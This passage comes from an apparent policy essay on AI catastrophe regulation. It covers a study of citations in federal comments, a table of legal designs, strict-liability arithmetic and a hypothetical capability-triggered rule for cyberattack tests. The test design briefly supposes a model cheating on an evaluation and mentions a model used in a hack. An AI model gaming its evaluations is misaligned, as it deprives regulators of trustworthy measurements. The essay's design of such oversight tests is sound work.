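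The two groups would pass many of the same laws. Their disagreement matters most when evidence is still missing after a government has asked for it. Casper's group treats ignorance caused by a company's secrecy as a reason for more regulation. That seems right when the company could easily have run the necessary test. It is less convincing when nobody knows how to run it, because then the lack of evidence is no basis for judging the company's conduct.

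Waiting for consensus would also be a demanding standard. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to help experts reach agreement roughly as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. The IPCC's authors discuss the evidence repeatedly and, where they cannot agree, state their uncertainty in terms tied to fixed probability ranges. But the panel has produced six main reports in 37 years, whereas AI's cyber abilities changed greatly during 2026 alone. A faster process that reported disagreement honestly would help legislators more than a full consensus that arrived several model generations late.

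### What evidence reaches regulators

Regulators also depend on the comments people send them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, and checked the model's accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand.

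Businesses included fewer citations in their comments than any group except private individuals. In comments of equal length, universities included 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same industries, cited 1.7 times as many sources as individual firms and relied more on legal and government material.

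Tran and colleagues conclude that companies are not overwhelming regulators with technical information, at least through this channel. They think the result conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they suspect may be a way to delay regulation. Counting citations cannot establish that motive or measure the value of the evidence, since two sentences about a company's unpublished test results could be more useful than ten links to news stories. The study also covers businesses of all kinds and federal AI policy in general, so it does not show how frontier developers argue about catastrophe. It leaves out private meetings with officials.

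Its figures on peer review are more directly useful to a legislator. About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, and fewer than half have passed it since. A rule that let regulators consider only peer-reviewed work would have excluded about two-fifths of the research people sent them, often the newest. That matters in a field where findings can be out of date within a year. A regulator could instead accept preprints and ask whether the data are public and whether anyone has repeated the result.

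### Five ways to legislate under uncertainty

Lawmakers have options between a strict law and no law. They can write a law that still works tolerably well if they have misjudged the danger. The table compares five designs, most of which appear in current laws and bills.

| Design | What it assumes | How it fails if the risk is small | How it fails if the risk is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies have useful information, and somebody will act on it | Companies produce paperwork that nobody needs | The public learns of a danger that no one has to stop |
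| Duties triggered by a measured ability | The test measures the ability that matters | Useful models arrive late | A dangerous model stays below the trigger |
| Expiry date | Better evidence will arrive, and legislators will respond to it | Companies bear the cost until the date arrives | Protection lapses because legislators cannot agree to renew it |
| Independent audit | Competent auditors exist and can afford to displease the company | Companies pay fees for routine approval | An auditor approves a plan that was never good enough |
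| Strict liability | Victims can prove the cause, and the company can pay | Insurance and lawsuits discourage some useful products | Compensation comes late and covers little of the loss |

Lawmakers should require the least proof for disclosure laws, because a mistaken one does little harm. The weakness of these laws is that disclosure alone does not reduce a risk. Cigarette packets carried a warning from 1966, and tobacco companies went on disputing the science for decades. A disclosure law is therefore most useful when someone, such as a regulator with emergency powers, can act on the information.

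An audit can check whether a company's disclosures are true. Until there are agreed standards for judging whether a company's tests were adequate, a law could require auditors to report what they checked and what they couldn't check, rather than certify that a model is safe.

Expiry dates suit rules based on forecasts. If a legislature limits AI development for two years because it expects rapid self-improvement, it can check how fast AI has improved before deciding whether to renew the limit. But a rule with an expiry date lapses if Congress fails to act, as it often does, and this favours the rule's opponents. The same applies to federal preemption. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked some state laws for only three years, so the states would have regained their powers if Congress had then deadlocked.

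Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Its main attraction is that legislators do not have to estimate the danger, since any company that expects a disaster has its own reason to take precautions. Courts also do not have to decide what counted as reasonable care for a technology that few people understood at the time.

A company cannot lose more than it owns, which weakens its incentive to prevent a disaster that would cost more than that. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. A purely selfish company would spend up to $10 million a year on prevention, although spending up to $1 billion could be worthwhile for society. Even a company that investors value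 at nearly $1 trillion could not pay for all the damage, because its shares would collapse after the disaster.

Compulsory insurance would help cover damage up to the policy limit, and insurers would have their own reason to inspect the company. But they would have no past cases on which to base the premium, so it might be little more than a guess. Liability therefore works best for serious but survivable harms, such as a billion-dollar cyberattack, and least well for the largest disasters, which supporters of catastrophe laws fear most.

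### From a test result to a legal duty

The benzene standard that the Supreme Court struck down contained a good model for a trigger, and nobody had challenged that part. Employers had to measure the benzene in the air. If the level was below 0.5 parts per million, they usually had nothing more to do. Between 0.5 and 1, they had to measure every quarter and offer exposed workers medical examinations twice a year. Above 1, they also had to change their equipment or working methods to bring the level down. Justice Stevens wrote that monitoring below the legal limit would let OSHA check whether it had set the limit correctly.

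Some AI companies already use similar steps voluntarily. Google sets a "critical capability level" for cyberattacks, at which a model could cut the cost of a serious attack by a factor of ten or more. Bommasani and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed a lower, early-warning threshold in 2025. In this system Google chooses the thresholds and does the measuring. A law could give both jobs to somebody else. In a hypothetical version with invented numbers, it might work like this:

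1. An independent laboratory switches off a new model's safeguards and gives it 20 attempts to break into a simulated, well-defended company network. The laboratory checks that the model did not cheat.
2. If the model never succeeds, the developer only has to report the result.
3. If it succeeds between one and nine times, the developer must also monitor how its staff use the model and pay for a new test every three months.
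4. If it succeeds ten times or more, the developer must also keep the weights private. It can offer the model to the public only if the laboratory, with the safeguards switched on, cannot get it to complete the attack in 20 more attempts.
5. The duties lapse after a year unless the regulator shows that they are still needed.

Suppose a laboratory gets a model to succeed in 12 of 20 attempts, but fails in all 20 further attempts after the developer switches on its safeguards. The developer can sell access to the model but cannot publish the weights. A year later, the regulator might find that browser makers and banks have improved their defences, or that equally capable open models are available, and let the duties lapse.

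But twenty attempts are too few. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so the test could easily fail to trigger any extra duty. A criminal who ran the same model 1,000 times could expect about 50 successes. With 100 attempts, the chance of missing such a model falls below 1%. The second test has the same weakness, because 20 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

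The choice of test matters even more. A rule based on AISI's hardest simulation would have put the two OpenAI models that solved it in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved it, would have faced no extra duties, even though it took part in the Hugging Face hack. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by basing the first trigger on an easier network and the second on a harder one. A model might also succeed in a simulation but pose little danger to real companies, in which case customers would have waited for it needlessly.

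Despite these faults, the rule has an advantage over a general argument about doom. A legislator can vote for it without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, as long as they think a model that can break into well-defended networks calls for some precautions. The developer can also dispute a test result by asking for a retest.

Such a rule would be harder to write for biological weapons. The results of Active Site's laboratory trial came out more than half a year after the models it tested, and a company that releases several models a year could not wait that long for each one. Computer-based tests are much quicker but can exaggerate how much a model helps with the physical work. A trigger for biology would therefore have to rely on quick tests that may set it off too early or on slow trials of older models.
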